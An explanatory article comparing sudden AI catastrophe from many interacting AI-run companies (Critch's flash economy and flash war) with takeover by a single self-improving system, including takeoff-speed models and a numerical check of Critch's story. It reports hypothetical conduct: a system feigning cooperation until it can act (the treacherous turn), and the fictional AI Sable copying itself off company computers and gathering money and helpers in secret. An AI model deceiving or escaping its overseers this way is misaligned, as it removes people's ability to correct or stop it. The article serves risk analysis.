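# Sudden AI catastrophe from many interacting systems compared with sudden takeover by one

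## Two kinds of sudden AI catastrophe, and what "fast" means

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) describe two main ways a disaster could happen suddenly. In one, a single AI system improves itself until nobody can oppose it, then takes control of the world to pursue goals that people do not share. In the other, many companies, funds and software agents, with AI making nearly all their decisions, interact so fast that people lose control of the economy without any single system seizing it.

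In both scenarios, people start something they cannot stop, but the causes differ, and so do the remedies. If the danger is one system with bad goals, the remedy is to give that system better goals or keep it contained. If the danger lies in the interactions among many systems, disaster could still occur even if each system passed a safety test on its own. The first scenario is better known, largely through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The AI researcher Andrew Critch named the second the "flash economy".

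### One power or many, slow or fast

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, sorts stories of AI catastrophe by whether one power ends up dominant or several do, and by whether takeoff is slow or fast. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Here, a fast takeoff lasts days to months and a slow one lasts years or more.

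| | One power | Many powers |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | One system builds up a lead over years until no rival can stop it | Companies automate over years until people can neither follow nor stop them |
| **Fast takeoff** | One self-improving system takes over | A flash economy, or a "flash war" |

Critch writes only about the right-hand column; the stories in the left-hand column come from other writers. The bottom row holds the two sudden catastrophes. On the right, the main story is the flash economy, an economy of AI-run units that forms and escapes human control within months. An AI-run unit is any company, fund, organisation or software agent whose decisions are made mainly by AI. A shorter story, the flash war, also belongs there. Two countries each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons and set it to answer a perceived attack with all-out retaliation. One system malfunctions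 and everyone dies. In a second version, the system alerts people who are under public instructions to retaliate, and everyone still dies.

The winner in the left-hand column is what Bostrom calls a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. The definition is broad enough to include a democratic world republic or a friendly machine. In the takeover story, the singleton is a misaligned AI system that no rival can oppose.

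The distinction between the table's two columns is less sharp than it looks. Bostrom allows a singleton to contain many independent agents with their own goals. One could even form without any agent conquering the others, if enough agents came to share the same values or enforce the same code on one another. AI-run companies that learned to act together would then also be a singleton. The cases differ in whether the system can solve global coordination problems, as Bostrom says every singleton can. A flash economy lacks that ability if no company or group of companies in it could stop a ruinous race.

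A would-be singleton needs a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world against all opposition. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, uses a stricter, chess-like definition in which the holder has an effective answer to every move its opponents could make. The difficulty of many prediction problems grows much faster than their size, so being slightly quicker or slightly better at forecasting than a rival helps little, and Takahashi concludes that a sure win takes overwhelming superiority. However, a lead gained by luck can become permanent if its holder exploits it before the others catch up. The time available for this depends on the *diffusion lag*, the time between one developer reaching a capability and others having it too.

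A world is *multipolar* when several AI systems, or the bodies that use them, hold comparable power. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, see some advantages in such a world. It would probably keep something closer to the existing balance of power, and it would be less exposed to the failure of any single system. They do not claim that multipolar outcomes are good overall, and Critch's stories give a reason for doubt, since such a world also has no single point where anyone could intervene. Takahashi describes a further case, an "ecosystem" of AI agents in which none can ever get far enough ahead to dominate. Nobody can shut such a network down because, as with the power grid, too much of human life depends on it. The flash economy resembles this ecosystem more than it resembles a standoff between great powers.

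Both stories also involve *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues goals that the people it should serve do not want. Most technical work on the problem aims to make one AI system try to do what its own user or owner wants, which can be called *single-system alignment*. This is a narrower goal than safety for everybody. A trading program that makes money for its fund as intended is aligned in this sense, even if a thousand such programs together wreck the market.

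### A process that outlives its participants

Critch calls what drives the many-system stories a *robust agent-agnostic process*, or RAAP, meaning a process among many agents that keeps going whichever agents carry out its steps. One example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person gets distracted, the rest keep walking and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is also agent-agnostic because the group arrives no matter who is in front, even though the person in front changes along the way and does more of the navigating.

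It can be easier to keep one member of the group away from the restaurant by talking the whole group out of going than by persuading that person alone. Critch suspects that the same holds for some routes to an AI catastrophe. In those cases, aligning or shutting down any one system or company would not stop the process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions they all operate under.

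A robust process probably has a feedback loop that keeps it on course. In an economy, the loop is competition. Firms that refuse to automate fall behind firms that do, and it makes little difference whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first. In the flash war, the loop is deterrence, with each side answering threats with threats. Critch does not want readers to treat the process as an agent with wishes, and adds that some such processes are good. Competition among private regulators to find better safety rules might be one example.

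There is little evidence for this robustness. Critch tells the slow version of the story three times, first with management automated early, then with engineering automated early, then with banks and governments that resist more, and all three end in the same place. The stories make the concept clear, but Critch chose their endings. Whether real economies would return to the same path after someone pushed them off it is an empirical question that fiction cannot settle.

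### Three things that can be fast

The table sorts stories by the speed of the technology, but even Critch asks readers not to dwell on that distinction, because such processes can arise at any speed. One problem is that "fast" can mean at least three different things.

"Fast" can describe growth in AI capability, meaning how quickly systems get better at planning, persuading, writing software and so on. It can also describe growth in physical production, meaning how quickly mines, factories, robots and houses multiply. Finally, it can describe the failure itself, meaning the time from the first thing going wrong to the damage being complete. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* draws part of this distinction. It separates "capabilities takeoff speed" (how quickly AI improves around and beyond human level) from "impact takeoff speed" (how quickly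 AI's effect on the world grows), and neither term refers to the speed of a failure.

A motorway pile-up in fog shows why the last kind needs its own heading. Thirty cars can be wrecked within a minute or two because each driver was following the tail lights ahead too closely to stop in time. This can happen even if the cars are no more powerful than last year's and factories build them no faster. No driver intends or controls the pile-up, and good brakes on one car don't stop the lorry behind from hitting it.

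The flash war is a catastrophe caused by many interacting systems. Critch classes it as a fast-takeoff scenario, but it doesn't require a fast takeoff. Two detection systems, a false alarm and a standing order to retaliate would be enough, and the AI would only need to be capable of monitoring a missile field. In Critch's account, the flash economy involves rapid growth in both capability and production. Takeover by a single system depends mainly on rapid growth in capability, because the system can build factories later, once nobody is left who could stop it.

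### Measuring takeoff

Some writers define the speed of an AI takeoff by calendar time. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises the fourth chapter of Bostrom's book, which measures takeoff from human-level general intelligence to radical superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Cotton-Barratt and Ord divide the scale differently, calling a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months and slow if it takes years or decades.

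Critch classifies the flash economy as fast, but its events run through one year and into the next, which makes it a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale. Two people can therefore agree about every event in a scenario and still disagree about whether it was fast.

A deeper problem with calendar bands is that nobody has a way to measure general intelligence. The research group AI Impacts notes that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are usually ambiguous. Cotton-Barratt and Ord themselves offer two possible endpoints: AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas, and a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. The world could reach the first endpoint years before the second.

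The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed that needs only economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before the first one-year doubling begins. It is fast if a one-year doubling occurs before any four-year doubling is complete. Even the four-year doubling in a slow takeoff requires growth of about 19% a year, some six times the roughly 3% of recent decades. At 3%, output takes about 23 years to double.

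The test can give a misleading result. The blog post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a hypothetical economy with two parts, one driven by AI and one not. If the AI part starts tiny and grows steadily, it has no visible effect on total output until shortly before it becomes much larger than the other part. Total output then jumps even though the technology progressed gradually.

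A reply to the post gives a simple case with the opposite result. Suppose AI can replace human labour perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. When AI output equals human output, at 1 unit each, the total is 2. A year later it is 4, which is the first one-year doubling. Four years before parity, AI output was one eighty-first of human output, so the total was barely above 1. With a little ordinary growth in human output, the economy had already doubled over those four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. Under these assumptions, the boundary is roughly a tripling of AI output each year, and much quicker growth would make the takeoff fast.

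Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that a slow takeoff is more likely than a fast one. He reasons that a slightly worse version of any technology is easier to build and so tends to come first, and that a slightly worse version of very powerful AI would already transform the world. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely, though the reading-group guide calls his argument for this one of the most controversial in the book, and the guide's author is not persuaded.

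The word "fast" can also mislead by implying concentration. Christiano describes the old dispute as one between a breakthrough within a small group, which futurists call a fast takeoff, and a continuous acceleration. That usage ties speed to concentration, which leaves the bottom right cell of Critch's table nearly empty by definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give a substantive reason to expect something similar. A slow takeoff gives developers time to license copies of their systems and competitors time to catch up, so many comparable powers are more likely when takeoff is slow. Whether a world can have both a sudden jump and many rivals is a real question about the flash economy, and a definition should not settle it.

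### What to ask of each case

The speed of a catastrophe is weak evidence of whether anyone could have prevented it. Three other questions are more useful, and they apply to real failures, such as the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, as well as to imagined ones.

*What warning was there?* The most useful kind of warning is a *warning shot*, a small or medium-sized accident that shows a larger danger before it arrives. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect that in a slow takeoff, where capability grows gradually, safety researchers would understand the threat much better. They also expect that public concern could reach the level of concern about climate change, with perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as before. A fast failure can also follow plenty of warning if the world has been changing slowly.

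*Until when could people have reversed it?* The *point of no return* is the moment after which people can no longer stop or undo the process, and it can come well before any damage shows. In the pile-up, it passes when the gap between cars shrinks below the stopping distance, while everyone is still driving comfortably. In a catastrophe that involves factories and food supplies, it may pass when people come to depend on machines they would otherwise switch off. Institutions also take time to react. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid AI progress would force decisions far faster than human institutions are suited to make them, with little room for long deliberation or trial and error.

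*What remedy would have worked?* For one dangerous system, the obvious candidate is single-system alignment. For many interacting systems, it may be a change to the rules that bind them all, or a *circuit breaker*, a rule or device that automatically halts activity when a set limit is crossed. On the motorway, the first approach is like training one careful driver, and the second is like lowering the speed limit for everybody when sensors detect fog. A remedy also has to take effect between the warning and the point of no return. A treaty that takes three years to negotiate is no use against a process that reaches that point in six months, unless negotiations started early.

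## Takeover by one self-improving system

In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a takeover by one AI system has four phases. In the first, human researchers do most of the work of improving the system. In the second, the system becomes better at AI research than they are and takes over that work, so each improvement helps it find the next. In the third, it forms a long-term plan and prepares in secret while still doing what its developers expect. In the fourth, it acts openly because it has a decisive strategic advantage and no longer needs secrecy.

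The takeover scenario doesn't require anyone to build a system that hates people. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, sets out the theses behind the book's conclusion. One is that we can infer little about a system's final goals from its intelligence. Another is that very different final goals give a system reasons to take the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. A third is that a superintelligent system would be able to bring any resources on Earth, including people, under its control. The first two explain why a system might seek control. Only the third, which concerns capability, depends on how quickly the system improves.

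### The treacherous turn

A misaligned system that understands its position has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, because its developers would retrain it or shut it down if it resisted. That reason disappears once they can no longer do either. Bostrom calls the switch from cooperation to open opposition the *treacherous turn*. The system's goals may be the same before and after the switch.

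This makes good behaviour poor evidence that a system is safe, because tests are informative only if a misaligned system would sometimes fail them. Suppose developers think there is a one in ten chance that their system is misaligned, and a misaligned system would pass their tests as reliably as a safe one. After the system passes, the chance is still one in ten, and a hundred more passes would not change it.

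For this argument to hold, the system must plan ahead, know that people are judging it and hide its plans well on its first attempt. A less skilled system would reveal its plans, which would warn people. A sudden takeover therefore requires capability to rise so quickly that the system can conceal such a plan soon after it can first form one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tell a more detailed version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A fictional company sets its new AI, Sable, to work on hard mathematics problems with an enormous amount of computing power. While working on them, Sable forms plans that its developers would reject, without giving them any sign. It copies itself onto computers outside the company's control, then acquires money and human helpers, while people keep using it as a helpful product. A disaster that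 Sable secretly causes makes people rely on AI even more, and by the time open conflict begins, they have no way to win it.

Sable's initial jump in ability comes largely from new methods and sheer computing power, so self-improvement matters less at the start than in Bostrom's version. The order of events is otherwise much the same. As with Critch's stories, its authors chose the ending, and the story is mainly useful for showing what would have to happen to reach it.

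### How fast could a system improve itself?

Bostrom describes the speed of improvement with a simple relation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the effort that people and machines put into making the system smarter, and *recalcitrance* is the effort each further unit of intelligence takes. The system's rate of improvement is by definition optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, so any prediction has to come from assumptions about these two quantities.

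The first assumption is that the system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. Bostrom calls the point after which this is true the *crossover*. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* illustrates how far an ordinary technology company is from that point. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its working time. Its next improvement then arrives about 1.0005 times as fast, a feedback effect too small to notice.

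After crossover, suppose that effort is proportional to the system's intelligence, *I*, and that recalcitrance is constant. Then

dI/dt = kI, which gives I = I₀eᵏᵗ

where I₀ is the starting level and *k* is a constant. Growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time. This makes two claims about the world. A system twice as intelligent does twice as much useful research, without waiting for more chips or slower human colleagues. And the hundredth unit of intelligence takes no more effort to find than the first.

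Now suppose recalcitrance also falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so that a unit of improvement takes half as much effort once the system is twice as intelligent. Then

dI/dt = kI²

Dividing dI/dt = kI² by I² and integrating gives 1/I₀ − 1/I = kt, or I = I₀/(1 − kI₀t). Intelligence grows without limit as t approaches 1/(kI₀), where the denominator reaches zero, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This result also depends on the strong assumption that discoveries get easier as more are made.

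In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Ben Hoffman works through both cases and adds a third, in which recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. The two effects then cancel out, and progress continues at a constant rate. Hoffman also questions the evidence for falling recalcitrance. Bostrom's example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, but the industry seems to have sustained that doubling by using more and more resources.

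Even the runaway case assumes that improvement is continuous. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and test each new system before that system can help with the next. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time this takes the *generation time*. He proves that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If it has a lower limit above zero, only finitely many generations can occur before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

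In this example, the starting level is 1, *k* is one quarter, and time is in years. The last column uses the same rule as the runaway case, but the system improves only once a year.

| Year | Rising recalcitrance | Constant recalcitrance | Falling recalcitrance, continuous | Falling recalcitrance, yearly steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.1 | 4 | 2.3 |
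| 4 | 2 | 2.7 | no finite value | 3.7 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 4.5 | – | 19 |
| 8 | 3 | 7.4 | – | about 3,200 |

With yearly steps, the system has less than quadrupled by the date when the continuous formula gives infinity. Four years later it has grown more than 3,000-fold. Ord's result therefore rules out infinite growth by a finite date but not a takeover, since a system needs only enough of a lead to beat its opponents.

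None of these curves has a defined unit of intelligence. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks roughly linear on the Elo rating scale. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Any claim that intelligence will grow exponentially therefore needs to specify the scale.

Bostrom had more specific reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level. A project could buy much more hardware, and a system that had just learned to read well could absorb the whole internet. A commenter on the reading-group guide asked why a project would wait until then to make such easy gains. Developers of today's language models trained on much of the public web and spent heavily on chips long before anyone had a superintelligent system, which weakens this part of the case for a sudden jump.

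### From intelligence to power over the world

A system that becomes very intelligent still has to turn its intelligence into control. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) breaks the route to a fast catastrophe into a chain of six conditions, in which "fast" means minutes to a couple of weeks and "slow" means months to years.

1. Somebody creates a superintelligent system.
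2. The system either has all the knowledge it needs at the start or lacks some of it.
3. If it lacks some, it acquires the rest quickly.
4. It quickly turns that knowledge into control, meaning the access, permissions and equipment to act.
5. Knowledge and control together make it capable of causing a catastrophe.
6. It quickly uses that capability for catastrophic ends.

Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, thinks the third and fourth links would often be slow. The third is slow when the missing knowledge is about the physical world, because experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. In drug development, making a molecule takes days to weeks, testing its toxicity takes weeks to months and clinical trials take years. The fourth is slow when institutions require independent checks, such as having two people approve an action or turn a physical key.

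There are two exceptions. If the dangerous equipment already exists and the system knows how to use it, the system needs no new science. If every step is digital, the system can run its experiments at the speed of computers. Luuk's examples are machine-speed financial transfers and changes to cloud services made with stolen or misused credentials, where nothing physical slows the process.

Luuk tests the argument in a simulation. Agents search through hypotheses, most of them useless, and more intelligent agents are more likely to pick the best one available. A test takes the same time whichever agent runs it. In the slow, physical version of the task, an agent that picked the best option 90% of the time was 8.9 times as fast as one that did so 10% of the time, close to the maximum possible advantage of nine times. But even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time in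 that version, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Adding authorisation delays to the digital version reduced the better agent's advantage from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

The ninefold ceiling follows from the set-up, in which a simulated agent can choose better tests but can't invent a quicker test or draw more conclusions from one result. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could work out a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk replies that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012. This is a good example of experiment lagging behind theory, but it doesn't show that the knowledge needed for a takeover would be delayed in the same way.

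A slow link also only delays the takeover. The treacherous turn assumes a system that waits before acting, and a system that can stay hidden for a week may be able to stay hidden for a year. The delay helps if people use it to find out what the system is doing.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a single project could get so far ahead of everyone else. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a blog post opposing his view, quotes his main reasons. He argues that innovations are typically tiny compared with the world economy, which grows steadily because so many people contribute to it. For one small AI venture to become more powerful than the rest of the world combined, including other AI systems, it would have to find an extraordinarily potent innovation, keep competitors from using it throughout the explosion, and manage enormous coordination problems inside its own organisation.

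Hanson has also asked why self-improvement should explode in AI when it didn't with other tools. The computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, for instance, proposed using computers to build better tools for building tools.

Yudkowsky answered Hanson in a long exchange that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He argues that past innovation is a poor guide because the human brain stayed much the same throughout. People improved their tools and institutions but could not redesign their own minds. An AI that rewrites its own design would not have this limit. He also points to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to the brain led to abilities that no other ape has. He compares self-improvement to a nuclear pile, which behaves quite differently once each fission triggers slightly more than one other.

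Both arguments can be right about the cases they draw on. In Hoffman's model, the choice between them depends on whether self-improvement is the fastest way for an AI to become more capable. If an AI could improve faster by earning money and buying chips than by working on its own code, its progress would stay tied to the wider economy. In the simplest version of the model, where software and hardware matter equally, the AI spends half its effort on each, whatever chips cost. If leading projects license their algorithms, others can assemble an equally good system, but projects that keep them private could build up a large lead, depending on how long the algorithms take to spread.

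*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* offers a different defence, that a superintelligent system could build its own economy from scratch and would find coordination easy. One comment under the post objects that the system becomes superintelligent only after it has grown, so its superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice or stop the early growth. Another answers that the owners might miss it anyway, because developers had no good measure of dangerous ability and no circuit breaker for training runs. The second comment's defence is better than the post's because it depends on ordinary failures of oversight, though it might no longer hold if measurement and oversight improved.

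Hanson thinks the world will probably go through a roughly decade-long transition within the next few centuries, most likely because of AI, after which the economy could double every few months or faster. He expects many ventures, each only a small part of that economy, so the world could survive a coup inside one of them. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore largely about how concentrated that growth would be, and the future he expects is closer to the many-system column of Critch's table.

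### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies now use their own systems heavily in research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, chatbots began producing short pieces of code for the company's staff in 2023, and agents began writing and editing whole files in 2025. The company warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduces. But a researcher who spends four times as much on AI might not make discoveries four times as fast.

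The most direct estimate comes from nine economists and researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. It depends on the product of three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort increases, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find;
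- how much effective research effort increases when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

Each is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%. If their product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself, and if it is below 1, the feedback dies out unless companies keep adding people or chips. The product is exactly 1 in Bostrom's case of constant recalcitrance and well above 1 in his runaway case. In ordinary industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones is well below the level needed for self-sustaining growth. AI is different because it can also do some of the research.

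Cunningham and colleagues measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. They calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive, and they estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", but that the figure has been rising and could soon reach 15%.

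The estimate is rough, partly because it relies on reported gains in engineers' productivity. In a July note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as a very loose first draft. They list several reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and computing power, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

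Some of the early gains may also be the easiest. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, based on reports that agents contribute to advanced research but take only the low-hanging fruit. Cunningham and colleagues give an example of a temporary spurt. If code already runs at 50% of its maximum possible efficiency, AI can make it at most twice as efficient, however good the AI becomes. They also distinguish narrow ability at improving algorithms from the broad abilities that matter in the rest of the economy. The first could accelerate without the second. That would be a serious obstacle to a takeover, because the system would need to be good at much more than writing efficient code.

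Rapid progress alone doesn't show that AI self-improvement has become self-sustaining, because companies are also buying more chips and hiring more people. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, based on the one used to study epidemics. Above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of systems. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can be rapid while the number is still below 1.

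If the loop does close, months are a more plausible timescale than hours. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, reports an estimate by Tom Davidson of Forethought that the most likely result is about three years of AI progress in one year, and possibly as many as ten years of progress. Each year, algorithmic progress has more than tripled the number of AI workers that a given stock of chips can run. Fitting three years of this progress into one would turn 10 million digital workers into about 270 million more capable ones. 80,000 Hours adds that few people now think an overnight explosion is plausible, because experiments and training runs take time.

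Self-improvement that takes months could still be fast enough to matter. Ord points out that as progress accelerates, a rival who stays a few months behind the leader falls further behind in capability. Larger jumps between one system and the next would also give people less chance to learn from AI of intermediate power. A single misaligned system that helped build its successors could corrupt all of them.

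### Warning, reversal and remedy

A takeover by one system may come without obvious warning, because the system would behave well until people could no longer stop it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes of a fast takeoff that "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." The clearest early sign would be AI research speeding up, which would indicate that the danger is growing but not whether a particular system is misaligned. People could reverse the process as long as they could shut down every copy of the system, but they would probably lose that ability while it was secretly preparing, before it did any visible harm. The remedy is to align or contain the system, and in a fast takeoff either measure would have to be in place before the system began to improve itself.

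## The flash economy: Critch's story of many AI-run companies

On 31 March 2021, Critch, a former algorithmic stock trader, published the story that gave the flash economy its name. The story, "The Production Web, v.1d", is one of several numbered versions in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A production web is a network of AI-run companies that supply one another and need nothing from anyone else. Critch takes no position on how fast such events could really happen, but he gives the story a timeline and many numbers so that readers can check whether it is consistent.

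### From a new currency to a planet of factories

On day 1 a fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency called GasCoin. It gains value if people use it a lot, so CoinMart also releases open-source software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are run by software instead of managers. Each DAO searches the web for businesses that could profit from a deal with one another and arranges it by email. It takes its cut through a smart contract, a program that pays out automatically once agreed conditions are met. Five DAOs are running by day 30 and dozens by day 60.

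Most DAOs discover within their first week that better bargaining earns more GasCoin, and they strike deals with human companies for computing power, which they use to try out new bargaining methods. By day 90, many can predict human institutions, including the stock market, extremely reliably, and can piece together private information from clues. Many also run their own AI research programmes.

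One DAO sets up anonymous news sites. Between days 90 and 100, DAO-run sites begin leaking true information about companies, chosen to make those companies more eager to deal with DAOs. By day 150, the DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company. The companies benefit, and so do their customers, who receive large amounts of free goods and services.

The DAOs then move into physical production. Several sign contracts with mining and construction firms for large, well-defended facilities, and with manufacturers for machines to run them. DAO research programmes designed most of those machines between days 90 and 120. All construction begins within the first six months.

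In months 6 to 12, a DAO that has grown rich on the stock market buys control of many major real-estate companies. It starts building free solar-powered homes, along with robotic farms to feed people. The project produces 10,000 houses a day at first and 100,000 a day by the end of month 12. Falling house prices might have turned homeowners against the project, so many of them receive free cars, yachts or new houses.

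Early in the second year, news breaks that the leaders of all nuclear-armed countries have agreed to scrap their nuclear weapons. One of the DAOs arranged the deal, and armed drones were used to pressure some of the leaders. The public celebrates. Three DAOs, including the housing DAO, then begin covering the Earth with factories that mine, manufacture and build more factories. When one of the three pulls ahead, they avoid a fight by dividing the planet and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors. Each DAO fortifies its sector against the others.

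People eventually agree that the DAO economy is working against their survival. By then its factories are everywhere and heavily defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out, and humanity dies.

No DAO rules the world at the end, so the story has no singleton. But one DAO brokers the disarmament of every nuclear power with the help of drones, a step that would fit just as well in a takeover by a single system.

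### Do the numbers work?

A team of ten carpenters with robots builds a house in six hours. The project hires 100,000 carpenters, enough for 10,000 teams, so it produces 10,000 houses a day only if each team builds one a day. Teams working around the clock would build 40,000, but carpenters need sleep, so one house per team per day is a sensible reading.

Critch compares the six hours with a human record of 3.5 hours. Shelby County Reporter's *World’s fastest house built in Montevallo* (2002) confirms the record, giving a time of 3 hours, 26 minutes and 34 seconds for a three-bedroom house in Alabama with plumbing and electricity. But the build took more than 150 volunteers, according to 95.3 The Bear's *Strange Alabama*. If they all worked throughout, that is over 500 hours of human labour, compared with 60 in the story. The robots would therefore have to do nearly nine-tenths of the work,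 so comparing only the times considerably understates their achievement.

Critch overstates the share of the world's carpenters that the plot would need to hire, which makes it look harder than it is. He puts 100,000 carpenters at almost 10% of the world's total, which implies little more than a million worldwide. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Carpenters* profile counts 889,700 carpentry jobs in the United States alone in 2025. 100,000 is about 11% of that number and a much smaller share of the world's carpenters.

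Critch also says that 10,000 houses a day roughly matches the previous global rate of urban construction. *This is what trillions in global-infrastructure investment look like* (Bertollini, 2019) gives a similar number, 13,000 buildings a day until 2050. That is an estimate of need, and one building can hold many homes, so it doesn't confirm the comparison. *Sustainable and Affordable Housing* (World Green Building Council, 2023) cites a United Nations estimate that the world must build 96,000 homes a day to house three billion people by 2030. The later rate of 100,000 houses a day would therefore be about enough to meet the world's housing need. At four people to a house, it would also house a billion people in just under seven years, whereas Critch allows the lifetimes of their children.

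The factories grow much faster. Each takes about six hours to assemble and gives rise to five more every day until its resources run out. (A factory that assembled one copy at a time would manage only four, so the work must overlap a little.) If the original keeps running, one factory becomes six after a day and 36 after two. After *t* days there are

N = 6ᵗ

factories. The Earth has roughly 150 million square kilometres of land. Ten days of growth gives about 60 million factories and ten and a half gives about 148 million, or one for every square kilometre. Starting with three factories, one for each DAO, saves about 15 hours. If every factory shut down after making its five copies, the number would grow fivefold each day, and covering the land would take just under twelve days.

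The growth is so steep that even large changes to the copying rate leave it quick.

| Copies each factory makes | Time for one factory to become 150 million |
|---|---|
| Five a day | 10.5 days |
| One a day | 27 days |
| One a week | About 6 months |
| One a month | About 2¼ years |

In the story these events take months, so the factories can't be multiplying at the full rate for long. One reason is that a factory surrounded by others has no free ground next to it, so new ones must go up at the edge of the built area unless machines travel further. Another is that, at the full rate, five-sixths of all the factories would appear on the last day, and all of them would need metal and electricity at once.

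So the plot would still work if a factory took a week to copy itself instead of six hours, because the copies would cover the land in half a year. The stronger assumption is that a factory can make a complete copy of itself, including the computer chips, from local materials, which no existing factory can do.

### Competition as a control loop

In Critch's account, competition is the feedback loop that keeps the flash economy on course. Production keeps speeding up because competition weeds out whatever is slower, including people.

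Suppose one DAO in the flash economy pauses so that people can check its deals. It closes fewer deals and earns less GasCoin, so it can buy less computing power, and its bargaining methods fall behind. Its customers move to a faster DAO, and it must then speed up or shrink. Shutting down one reckless DAO likewise has little effect, because other DAOs can make the deals it would have made.

The strength of this loop depends on how much being careful slows a company's growth. If careful companies start with 90% of the economy and grow by 10% a month, while reckless ones grow by 20%, the reckless companies reach half the economy in about 25 months. If the reckless companies grow by 11% a month instead, the same change takes about 20 years, which would leave governments plenty of time to notice and change the rules.

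For the flash economy to happen, the loop has to work in weeks. If the share of business that goes through DAOs rose from 1% on day 60 to 99% on day 150, DAO business would have to double relative to the rest of the economy about once a week. Skipping a few checks is unlikely to give anyone that much of an advantage, so most of the advantage would have to come from new abilities.

Critch thinks competition also makes self-copying factories more likely. A singleton could build them too, but companies that trade and compete are under pressure to produce quickly, and the faster ones displace the others. This is one of his better arguments for taking the many-system story seriously as a separate danger.

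However, the ending of Critch's story shows that rivals can agree to stop competing. The three factory-building DAOs agree on borders even though one of them is winning. They could also agree to leave the farmland alone, but they don't, and competition by itself doesn't explain why. Perhaps none of them cares about farmland, which would make this partly a story about misaligned systems.

Critch says humanity's death in his stories can be explained either by the many organisations that each played a part or by the pressure that acted on all of them. He describes the two explanations as compatible, just as chemistry and biology can both describe the human body.

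### The same ending over several years

In the slow version, v.1a, the production web grows out of ordinary companies. Technology firms sell a software assistant that analyzes a company's cash flow, communications and office relationships, then recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can manage their staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind, and some that use it replace even their chief executives.

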